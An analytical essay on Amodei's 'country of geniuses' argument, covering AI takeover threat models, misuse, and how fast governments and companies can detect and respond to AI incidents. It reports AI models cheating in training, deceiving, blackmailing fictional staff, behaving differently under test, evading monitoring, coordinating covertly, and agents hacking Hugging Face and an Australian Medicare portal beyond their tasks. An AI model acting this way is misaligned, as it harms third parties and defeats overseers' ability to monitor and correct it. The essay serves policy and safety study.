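Slow adoption of AI protects most against harms that come from its ordinary use. Mass unemployment, for example, requires many firms to reorganise their work, and an AI system can mismanage a power grid only if someone has put it in control.

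## Why would such a "country" be dangerous, and does the comparison hold?

Rapid AI progress would lead to catastrophe only if someone or something used the AI's abilities destructively, or if those abilities accidentally disrupted society. Amodei looks for ways this could happen by taking the phrase "country of geniuses" literally.

### The adviser's report

He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state and must decide what to worry about when his 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The geniuses take ten mental actions for each one of ours, so if the government needs a month to agree on a response, they get ten months' worth of thinking done.

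Amodei would worry about five things. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might obey anyone, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might own it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment. The flood of new technology might also destabilise the world in ways nobody intended. He thinks a competent adviser would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

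The thought experiment is a better argument for paying attention than for expecting disaster. It assumes the geniuses' abilities but leaves open what they, or the people who control them, will try to do. Each of the five dangers rests on a different assumption about those aims, which needs its own evidence.

### Hostile aims

Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Having no bodies wouldn't necessarily stop the geniuses, since they could take control of self-driving cars and other robots, or manipulate and pay people. He is uncertain whether they would choose to take over.

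Amodei rejects two confident predictions about how AI will behave. One is that AI will do only what its developers train it to do, but tests have already found models deceiving people, blackmailing fictional employees and cheating. The other is that AI will inevitably seek power, because training on many different goals teaches it that power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei thinks this assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a variety of humanlike "personas" from human writing.

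He assumes less himself. Training is so complicated that it produces strange behaviour, some of which will be persistent and destructive, and that could be enough to make a very capable system dangerous. A model might, for instance, conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how hard such failures are to foresee. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then became destructive in other ways, which Amodei attributes to the model deciding that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help them understand the environments. The remedy was simple, but they had to notice the problem first. Tests may not reveal such problems, because models can behave differently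 when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered another model internally so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that Amodei understates the danger and misrepresents people who are more worried. He argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with many goals, or one unsure of its goals, would also have reason to seek it. He expects AI's humanlike quirks to fade as it becomes more capable. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the post quotes a similar point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of an AI takeover for more than two decades. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence with a hundred goals is as dangerous as one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

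This is a good answer to Amodei's complaint about a single narrow goal. It doesn't show that training will produce systems that pursue any set of goals so relentlessly, and nobody has been able to observe a system far beyond human ability. The experiments support the claim that hostile aims are possible, but they don't show how likely they are.

thezvi also objects that the essay treats progress as if it would mostly stop at the level of geniuses. Amodei doesn't believe this. He told Patel that models would keep getting smarter, although the additional intelligence might eventually matter less. But the objection does apply to the thought experiment, in which the adviser faces people of fixed ability. A real system might be building its replacement while the adviser was still writing the report.

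Commenters on the LessWrong copy disagree about whether an AI system smarter than people would build something much smarter than itself. One thinks it would see the danger and hold back until it could control the result. Another replies that companies will probably create such a system by training it to do research, so its strongest drive would be to continue doing research. Both are guessing. The first commenter adds that an AI takeover without superintelligence might be more likely to kill everyone, because the system would be less able to avoid damage it didn't want.

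### Malicious users and ambitious owners

If the AI always obeys, the danger depends on who gives the orders. Amodei worries most about biology. People with the skill to release a plague usually have a good education, a career and much to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. An expert AI adviser could give the skill to people who have only the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

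How much that matters depends on how many people try. Suppose 80 people a year attempt an attack, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 8 percent a year, and tripling each person's chance raises it to 21 percent. If only one person a year tries, the same tripling raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

Amodei considers this the best objection to his concern. Violent people may not want a weapon that could infect them and is hard to aim, or may lack the patience for months of work. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years. By June 2026, Amodei was calling the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview and its implications for cybersecurity. This example is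 evidence of what a malicious user could do, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would have hostile aims.

Amodei worries that actors who are already strong could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to rule has to overcome everyone else, whereas a terrorist only has to get past the weakest defence. Their tools could include swarms of armed drones, surveillance of all communications, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. Dictators today need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but they would need far fewer of these people if they had obedient AI.

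Amodei is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. thezvi finds it curious that the companies come fourth, and thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei admits that the subject is awkward for the head of an AI company. He gives weight to a government's record of repression in his ranking, but a company would have access to the most capable system first.

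Nuclear weapons might deter a country from using AI for conquest. Amodei replies that AI might locate nuclear submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. The country might also win through propaganda and surveillance, without any moment that justified a nuclear response. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible. Finding submarines depends on what sensors can detect through seawater, and greater intelligence may not help much with that.

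### Damage without an enemy

The economic danger is that AI could replace human labour in general, faster than people can find other work. This could happen even if the AI had no hostile aims and its owner meant no harm. When machines took over farming, workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thinks AI will also be good at the new jobs, so displaced workers may have no comparable work to move to.

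He also worries about who would receive the income. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI did the same work for a fifth of the cost and one company had a quarter of the market, its revenue would be:

$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion a year

This assumes that AI can replace all labour, and that competition won't lower the price further or reduce the company's share. Even if both assumptions hold, unemployment and inequality become a political catastrophe only if governments fail to redistribute enough of the gains. Amodei fears they might fail, because democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. thezvi thinks people will lose the leverage this need gives them, however the wealth is divided.

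The last danger Amodei lists, side effects, is a catch-all. Attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable, or people might let AI direct every detail of their lives. This danger also depends on such problems appearing faster than people can recognise and correct them, which is plausible for some technologies but too general to test.

### How a datacenter differs from a country

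The comparison conveys the size of the workforce well. It also makes clear that the copies could plan, specialise and negotiate, which is easy to miss when AI is called a "tool". But the copies are less self-sufficient than a country, which has territory and usually produces some of its own food and energy. They run on chips that a company owns, in buildings that depend on people for electricity, cooling and repairs.

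Nate Hagens, who studies how energy and materials limit economies, writes in *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) that a country also has a "metabolism". The datacenters need copper, water, concrete and transmission lines, and they compete with other users for all of them. Hagens expects permits, grid capacity and local water shortages to slow their growth. His main criticism is that Amodei's essay barely mentions these subjects, an omission he calls a "ginormous blind spot".

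That is partly unfair, since Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and bases his policy towards China on them. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* goes further than Hagens and accuses him of dismissing worries about water and energy as "tired old hot-button issues". In the essay, that phrase refers to other issues that distract politicians from AI. But Amodei does call AI's water use insignificant, and he says very little about energy.

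Dependence on physical resources reduces the danger because it limits how quickly the country can grow and lets the owner turn the system off. The owner can also delete copies of the model, restore an earlier version, read records of the copies' work and examine the model's internal calculations. No government has that kind of control over a foreign population.

It protects less against a sudden danger. A software-driven intelligence explosion would use chips already installed, so a copper shortage would come too late to stop it. The off switch is useful only if the owner notices a problem and is willing to shut the datacenters down, which gets harder once hospitals, banks and armies rely on them. Hagens speculates that heavily indebted governments may already be counting on AI for economic growth, and so feel they have no choice but to continue.

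The copies may also have no shared goal. Two rival banks can use the same model, and each copy will follow its own bank's instructions. That makes a united uprising less likely than the word "country" suggests, unless the copies share a flaw. In that case, a situation that made one copy behave badly could have the same effect on millions at once.

Copies could also coordinate more easily than people. Human conspirators have to find one another, build trust and avoid being overheard. Two identical copies in identical situations could each work out what the other would do without sending a message that anyone could intercept. thezvi thinks even different AI systems will probably be good enough at this kind of reasoning to coordinate almost perfectly. The evidence so far involves ordinary communication. The OpenAI agents that Chan and colleagues describe coordinated through a message board,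 which investigators could later read.

Finally, a country's population can't be stolen, but an AI model can. Someone who steals the model's file can run as many copies as their chips allow. A thief with a thousandth of the computing in Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI could run about 20,000 of the 20 million researchers. The model could also copy itself to outside computers. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form lasting networks there, where their owners could no longer shut them down.

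### One country or several?

Several companies might build such systems at about the same time, and well-behaved systems could then restrain a dangerous one. Amodei doubts this would be enough, because the companies use similar training methods and their systems may share the same flaws.

Suppose there are ten systems and each has a 1 percent chance of being hostile. If the flaws that would make them hostile are independent, the chance that all ten are hostile is practically zero, but the chance that at least one is hostile is almost 10 percent. If they all share the same flaw, both chances are 1 percent. Having many different systems is therefore safer only if the good ones can stop the bad one. If a hostile system had a weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against, ten independent systems could be more dangerous than one.

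In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world, leaving one such "country" instead of several. Hanson argued that this was very unlikely. Innovation usually consists of many small improvements from many places, and a group that buys, copies and shares ideas will tend to outperform one that works alone. Farming and industry both greatly accelerated growth, but neither let a single small group take over the world. He also thought intelligence depended on a vast store of knowledge, which no isolated team could quickly accumulate.

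Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had left the human brain unchanged, whereas an AI system could improve the thing that does the inventing. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which a small change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Human brains are structured much like chimpanzee brains, yet the differences were enough for people to build civilisations. He also doubted that AI projects with different designs could easily trade improvements, so rivals might gain little from sharing while the leader extended its lead.

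So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Building it takes enormous amounts of data, chips and money, and several companies use similar methods. In METR's measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the longest time horizon in August 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in November. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models. Amodei writes that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast.

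Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods could achieve a great deal without people entering the knowledge by hand. His main claim is still untested, because AI doesn't yet improve itself without a lot of human help. Public releases may make the race look closer than it is, since a company can use a better model internally before its rivals see it.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A three-month lead means little at AI's current pace. If progress became ten times faster, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

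The equation for automated research can show how the gap between two companies might change. Suppose they have the same chips and methods, but one automates its research three months before the other. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than its rival's. The first two cases use Chan and colleagues' values, one with continuous improvement and the other with three-month rounds of training. In the third, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

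| Time since the leader automated research | Accelerating, continuous | Accelerating, three-month rounds | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 15 months | 4.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 35 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |

Only the first case produces the kind of runaway advantage that Yudkowsky predicted and Amodei fears. With three-month rounds, the lead grows slowly enough that a rival could still catch up by copying methods or stealing the model. If progress slows, the lead shrinks even without theft.

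Chips can matter more than a head start. In the first case, a rival with twice as many chips for its AI researchers would progress 2.6 times as fast at first and would overtake the leader within two months of automating its own research. This supports Amodei's emphasis on export controls. He estimates that the United States is several years ahead of China in producing advanced chips in quantity, a far longer lead than any company has had in software. He wants democracies to use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, which would require them to give up part of their lead.

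Even a small lead could be decisive if it included one crucial ability. Amodei told Patel that there might be a few critical moments, such as when one side could break into any computer and the other had no equivalent defence. Patel was sceptical because three years earlier he had kept asking about a decisive moment two or three years away, but AI had simply continued to improve and spread. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but that the spread of AI to other countries and companies could also preserve the balance.

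A balance between two AI powers might not be peaceful either. Amodei thinks nuclear deterrence has been stable because each side knows the other can destroy it. With AI, each might believe it had a 90 percent chance of winning. At least one would be wrong, but both would be more willing to fight. A country that expected to fall further behind every month would also have a reason to attack early. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke such an attack, so the danger could begin before anyone had built a country of geniuses.

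## How fast can governments and companies react?

"No time to react" is a comparison between two periods. One runs from the first sign of a danger to serious harm. The other is how long people take to notice the sign, decide what to do, do it, and wait for it to work. They react in time if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time from first sign to serious harm

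Suppose an AI system first behaves dangerously 100 days before it does serious harm. If its developer needs 60 days to notice, the government needs 30 days to decide, and everything else takes 15 days, the response comes five days too late. If any one of these steps were a week shorter, the response would come before the harm.

Nobody knows how much warning there would be before AI became far more capable than it is today. Response times are easier to study, because governments and companies have responded to many other dangers. In the cases below, they took from about a day to more than five years to respond.

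### How long new laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. In little more than three years of that period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from minutes to many hours.

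The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so one could also say that Europe took 44 months to respond to that kind of AI. More than half of that time came after the Act became law, because legislators gave companies and regulators two years to prepare. Legislators who saw an emergency could set a shorter period.

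American states have moved faster. In March 2025, a New York legislator introduced the RAISE Act, which makes developers of the most advanced models disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, but the audits it requires are not due until 2028.

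International agreements can take even longer. The inspection systems behind treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades to build, according to Anthropic (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

Some of this slowness protects against bad laws. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks that detailed AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers, which is why Anthropic supported disclosure rules first. The EU's 2021 proposal, which left out general-purpose models, is some evidence for his view. But a government that waits until the danger is clear has less time to respond.

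### What emergencies show

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power they need. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, using a power Congress granted in 1932. The wider bank rescue needed a new law. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion on 20 September, the House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and the president signed a revised version on 3 October. The first payments reached banks on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's collapse.

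Those 43 days leave out the period of warning. Credit markets began to seize up in August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. The rescue helped end the banking panic but came too late to prevent a deep recession, and American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009.

The first public report of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan came on 31 December 2019. The US government took 87 days from then to enact a relief law worth about $2 trillion, and only 16 of those days came after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The law was quick by the standards of Congress and supported household incomes, but it couldn't stop the virus from spreading.

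The fastest government response to AI so far came in June 2026. On a Thursday, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards, Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the White House that users could get around the safeguards. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relies on Politico, officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for every customer because it had no practical way to tell foreign users from Americans.

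The order was quick partly because of its legal form. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. The government also had to deal with only one company, which could switch the models off because customers reached them through its servers. A letter could not have withdrawn an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

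In all these cases, it helped that officials could see the problem. They could watch share prices fall in 2008 and hospitals fill in 2020, and in June 2026 they had a demonstration of the bypass. A gradual loss of control inside a company's datacenter might not be as visible.

### Did the June order work?

The order ended public access, but it isn't clear that it prevented any harm. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without one. If so, attackers lost little, while people who used the models to protect their own software lost a tool. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same method. The evidence behind that suspicion is not public, and Anthropic disputes it.

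The haste also caused problems. Jimmy Goodrich, a supporter of export controls, called the order "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing their research. Businesses that had built the models into their products faced sudden interruptions. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for anything that still called the models.

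The legal basis was weak as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few named countries but applied to foreigners everywhere. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, which makes it hard to argue that answering a foreigner's question "exports" a model. A lawsuit followed on 23 June.

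A week later, the department lifted the order. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. So the order may have had more effect as an example than during the 18 days it lasted. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew what his bureau could do if they ignored the government's voluntary scheme, under which developers can share a model up to 30 days before release. Members of both parties still objected to how his bureau worked. Democrats complained of rule by private letter, and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

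The case shows that a government can, within about a day of hearing of a problem, stop a company from selling a model. Stopping development would take a broader order. This one left Anthropic's American staff free to use the models in their research, and a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside the company.

### Finding out that something has happened

Officials can't decide how to respond to a problem until someone tells them about it. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long that takes, even when nobody is trying to keep the problem secret permanently.

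OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an intrusion that OpenAI says lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An outside investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

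The other case took much longer. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and messages the government later gave to parliament.

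| Event | Date in Australia | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| the agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| the agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| the agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| the prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

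The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. People might have responded faster to a breach less minor than this one, but only once they knew about it. OpenAI wrote to the agency 83 days after the breach, and the portal was closed five days later. If the agency had reacted instantly, the total time would have been only 6 percent shorter.

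OpenAI found the breach while looking back through what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. It took another four weeks to notify the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's own systems did not detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the inquiry to find out why, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

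The agency then lost time in more ordinary ways. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. Nobody saw the message for 35 hours, and a weekend then added to the delay. On the ninth day, an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, twelve days after its email, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

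Some of these delays would be easy to remove. A named contact in each government and a fixed deadline for telling the victim might have saved a month in the Medicare case. OpenAI has since promised to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting someone else go on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Describing an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication but not a private warning to the victim.

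Faster notification wouldn't have helped with the first 54 days, when OpenAI itself had no record of the breach. Time horizons grow by about half in 54 days if they double every 89 days, the rate METR measured in January. An AI company could be far along in developing its next model before it learned what the last one had done.

### Why attacks can outrun defences

Even a government that learns of a danger at once may have to wait for its defences to work. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus and a vaccine. AI could speed up the design of both, but the virus then spreads from person to person on its own, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and inject each person individually.

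Design took up little of the time needed to develop and deliver the COVID vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days from genome to authorisation, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time. Making and delivering the vaccines took longer still, and at the end of 2021 about half the world's population had not yet had a full course.

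Early in 2020, Covid infections doubled about every three days in several countries, which is a 25-fold increase in two weeks. Shortening the vaccine trials to two months, which Amodei thinks would have been enough, would have saved a great many lives. But other measures, such as masks, testing and staying at home, would still have been needed for months to hold the disease back.

How dangerous a given rate of AI progress is depends heavily on which abilities AI gains first. Chan and colleagues warn that models that can help design a pathogen could arrive before reliable safeguards against misuse. The same rate of progress would be less dangerous if AI first became good at detecting new diseases or at designing treatments that work against many viruses.

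Computer security looks more balanced, because both sides work with software. An AI system that can find a flaw can often fix it, and copies of it can work for defenders as easily as for attackers. Chan and colleagues think that threats and protections could both advance at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other, though they note that human organisations could still slow the defenders down.

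On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, a malicious program called WannaCry began to spread through the same flaw. It infected more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals, because their owners had not installed the fix. The fix already existed, so a better programmer at Microsoft couldn't have helped. The hospitals needed someone to test it on their equipment, choose a time when the machines could be offline, and install it.

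AI makes this gap more dangerous when it speeds up attackers' work but not the installation of repairs. An attacker can study a repair to work out which flaw it closes. If that once took experts a month and AI does it in a day, an organisation that installs the repair after 59 days is exposed for 58 days instead of 29. Goldstein writes that Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand flaws in systems believed to be highly secure. Finding flaws is the first step in repairing them, but somebody still has to check each repair and install it on every affected machine.

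This delay can sometimes be avoided. Most phone updates install automatically overnight, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it for all its customers at once. The delay is longest in old hospital equipment, factories and power stations, where a faulty update can also do harm and an attack would matter most.

### AI on the side of the defenders

Governments and companies can use AI too, and for some of their tasks it should help a great deal.

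In the Medicare case, an AI system could have read OpenAI's email when it arrived at 2:42 a.m., tested the flaw that night and alerted the right officials before the workday began, which would have eliminated most of the five days the agency took. AI can also improve detection. No group of people could read billions of agent runs, so OpenAI must have relied on software for most of its review, and better software might have found the breach while it was still happening. Finally, AI can make repairs in bulk. Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic dealt with ordinary errors, but many security flaws are errors of the same kind.

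There is less evidence for government as a whole. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, in which an AI system helped groups of people find common ground on divisive questions. They recommend that governments find safe ways to use AI in their own policy work. Results from volunteers may not carry over to a parliament, where members often disagree because their interests conflict and one side may gain from delay.

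AI also can't eliminate delays that people choose. It could have drafted and translated the EU's AI Act in days, but two of the five years were a grace period, and much of the rest was spent on negotiation between elected governments and the European Parliament. The talks before the June order took 24 hours because officials were trying to persuade Anthropic, and faster drafting would not have shortened them.

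Governments can, however, make some decisions before they need them. Amodei proposes that drug regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI prediction in place of an animal test, or an early measurement in place of a long trial. Regulators could then adopt such methods as soon as the methods worked. He thinks these reforms might also help defend against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that governments should prepare emergency measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because normal policymaking couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion. The Federal Reserve's loan to AIG worked this way, under a law passed 76 years earlier.

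The harder problem is how much authority to give the AI. If a defence has to wait for a person's approval, it can respond only as fast as that person can understand the situation. Letting the AI act alone is much faster, but people then have to trust a system that may have the same flaws as the one they are defending against. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge. Giving AI narrow powers that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a server for an hour, would gain much of the speed at less risk, but few such measures exist against a disease or a military attack.

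### Response times beside takeoff times

The table compares these cases with takeoffs lasting six weeks, 17 months (the length of Chan and colleagues' accelerating example) and ten years. Each percentage is the share of the takeoff that would be over by the time the response finished, if the response began on the first day of the takeoff and took as long as it did in reality.

| Response | Time taken | Six weeks | 17 months | Ten years |
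|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5, from warning to order | about 1 day | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Hugging Face, from intrusion to OpenAI tracing it | 9 days | 21% | 2% | under 1% |
| US bank rescue, from Lehman's failure to first payments | 43 days | too late | 8% | 1% |
| US pandemic relief, from first report to law | 87 days | too late | 17% | 2% |
| Medicare portal, from access to closure | 88 days | too late | 17% | 2% |
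| Moderna's vaccine, from genome to authorisation | 11 months | too late | 66% | 9% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 22 months | too late | too late | 18% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 63 months | too late | too late | 53% |

In a ten-year takeoff, even the EU would have time to pass and enforce a law, though perhaps not to correct it if it proved wrong. In a 17-month takeoff, governments would have to rely on existing powers or emergency laws. In a six-week takeoff, they could do little that hadn't been authorised in advance, and an incident as hard to notice as the Medicare breach would come to light after the takeoff was over.

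The middle column is too optimistic about responses that start late, because in an accelerating takeoff AI improves more during a given delay if that delay comes later. In Chan and colleagues' example, software becomes about 1.5 times better during the first 88 days and about 13 times better during the last 88. Near the end, a company that took as long to discover and report a problem as OpenAI did in Australia would be describing a system far less capable than its successors. Serious harm could also come well before the takeoff finished, which would shorten the time available in every column.

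## Would there be warning, and could development be slowed?

A government that needs 22 months to bring a law into effect could still act in time if clear signs of danger appeared two years in advance, or if AI companies slowed development in the meantime. The conclusion that nobody will have time to respond depends on neither of these happening.

### Small failures before large ones

AI may become dangerous one ability at a time. Chan and colleagues accept that systems could be superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time. In June 2026, Amodei similarly treated the cyber risks of Claude Mythos Preview as the first in a series of dangers. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

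Small failures can also show what a large one would look like. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did little damage, but they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So many minor cases would not have come to light if AI systems hid every failure until the catastrophic one.

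This kind of warning depends on how long AI takes to go from narrow to general ability, which could be a short time. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and gives the winner a large advantage. AI research would then be one of the first superhuman abilities, and it would speed up the development of all the others. If the step from narrow to general ability would take three years at today's pace, it would take less than four months at ten times that pace.

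People may also see a warning and do too little about it. Amodei writes that it is easy to dismiss the Hugging Face attack because nobody was hurt, or to treat it as one company's mistake. OpenAI responded by reviewing its agents' past activity, but in September a configuration error let one of its research models reach the internet.

### What outsiders can't see

Companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them. Amodei has written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to the techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. He offered this as an example of caution, but it also shows that a company can have a model for months before the public does. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research internally without anyone outside knowing. They find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research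 poorly or don't specify what companies should report.

In November, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

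METR could measure this only because Anthropic invited it to, and readers can't fully check the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of the report. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would give the public a better warning but also increase the danger by helping other companies speed up.

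The companies may miss problems too. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in research may lose the expertise they need to notice faults.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring three kinds of information. The first would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely, such as how much shortages of compute and data slow research. The second would help detect when one is beginning, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains. The third concerns human control, including how a company decides to use a new system more widely in its own research, how it supervises that system, and what has gone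 wrong.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed list, with 14 measures, and recommends that companies begin with the easier ones. The table shows a selection of the 14.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Who should collect it |
|---|---|---|
| use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | whether people still make the important choices | companies; governments, in confidence |
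| incidents in which AI subverts the research process | whether systems work against their supervisors | companies; governments, in confidence |
| division of compute between uses | how much goes to automated research | companies; governments, in confidence; outsiders, from public sources |
| share of research spending that goes to capital | whether machines are replacing researchers | companies; governments, in confidence |
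| how researchers spend their time | whether they still check the work | companies |
| reviews of how well past oversight worked | how many errors people missed | companies, with the most effort |

Several of these measures are more informative together. If AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either trend alone. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a company's staff can check 1,000 code changes a day. If its AI systems go from making 800 changes a day to 4,000, the share that staff can check falls from all of them to a quarter.

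The paper suggests that governments might collect some figures as industry-wide totals to protect trade secrets. But such totals can hide a sharp increase at one company. If five companies do equal amounts of automated research and one quadruples its amount while the others stay the same, the industry total rises by only 60 percent.

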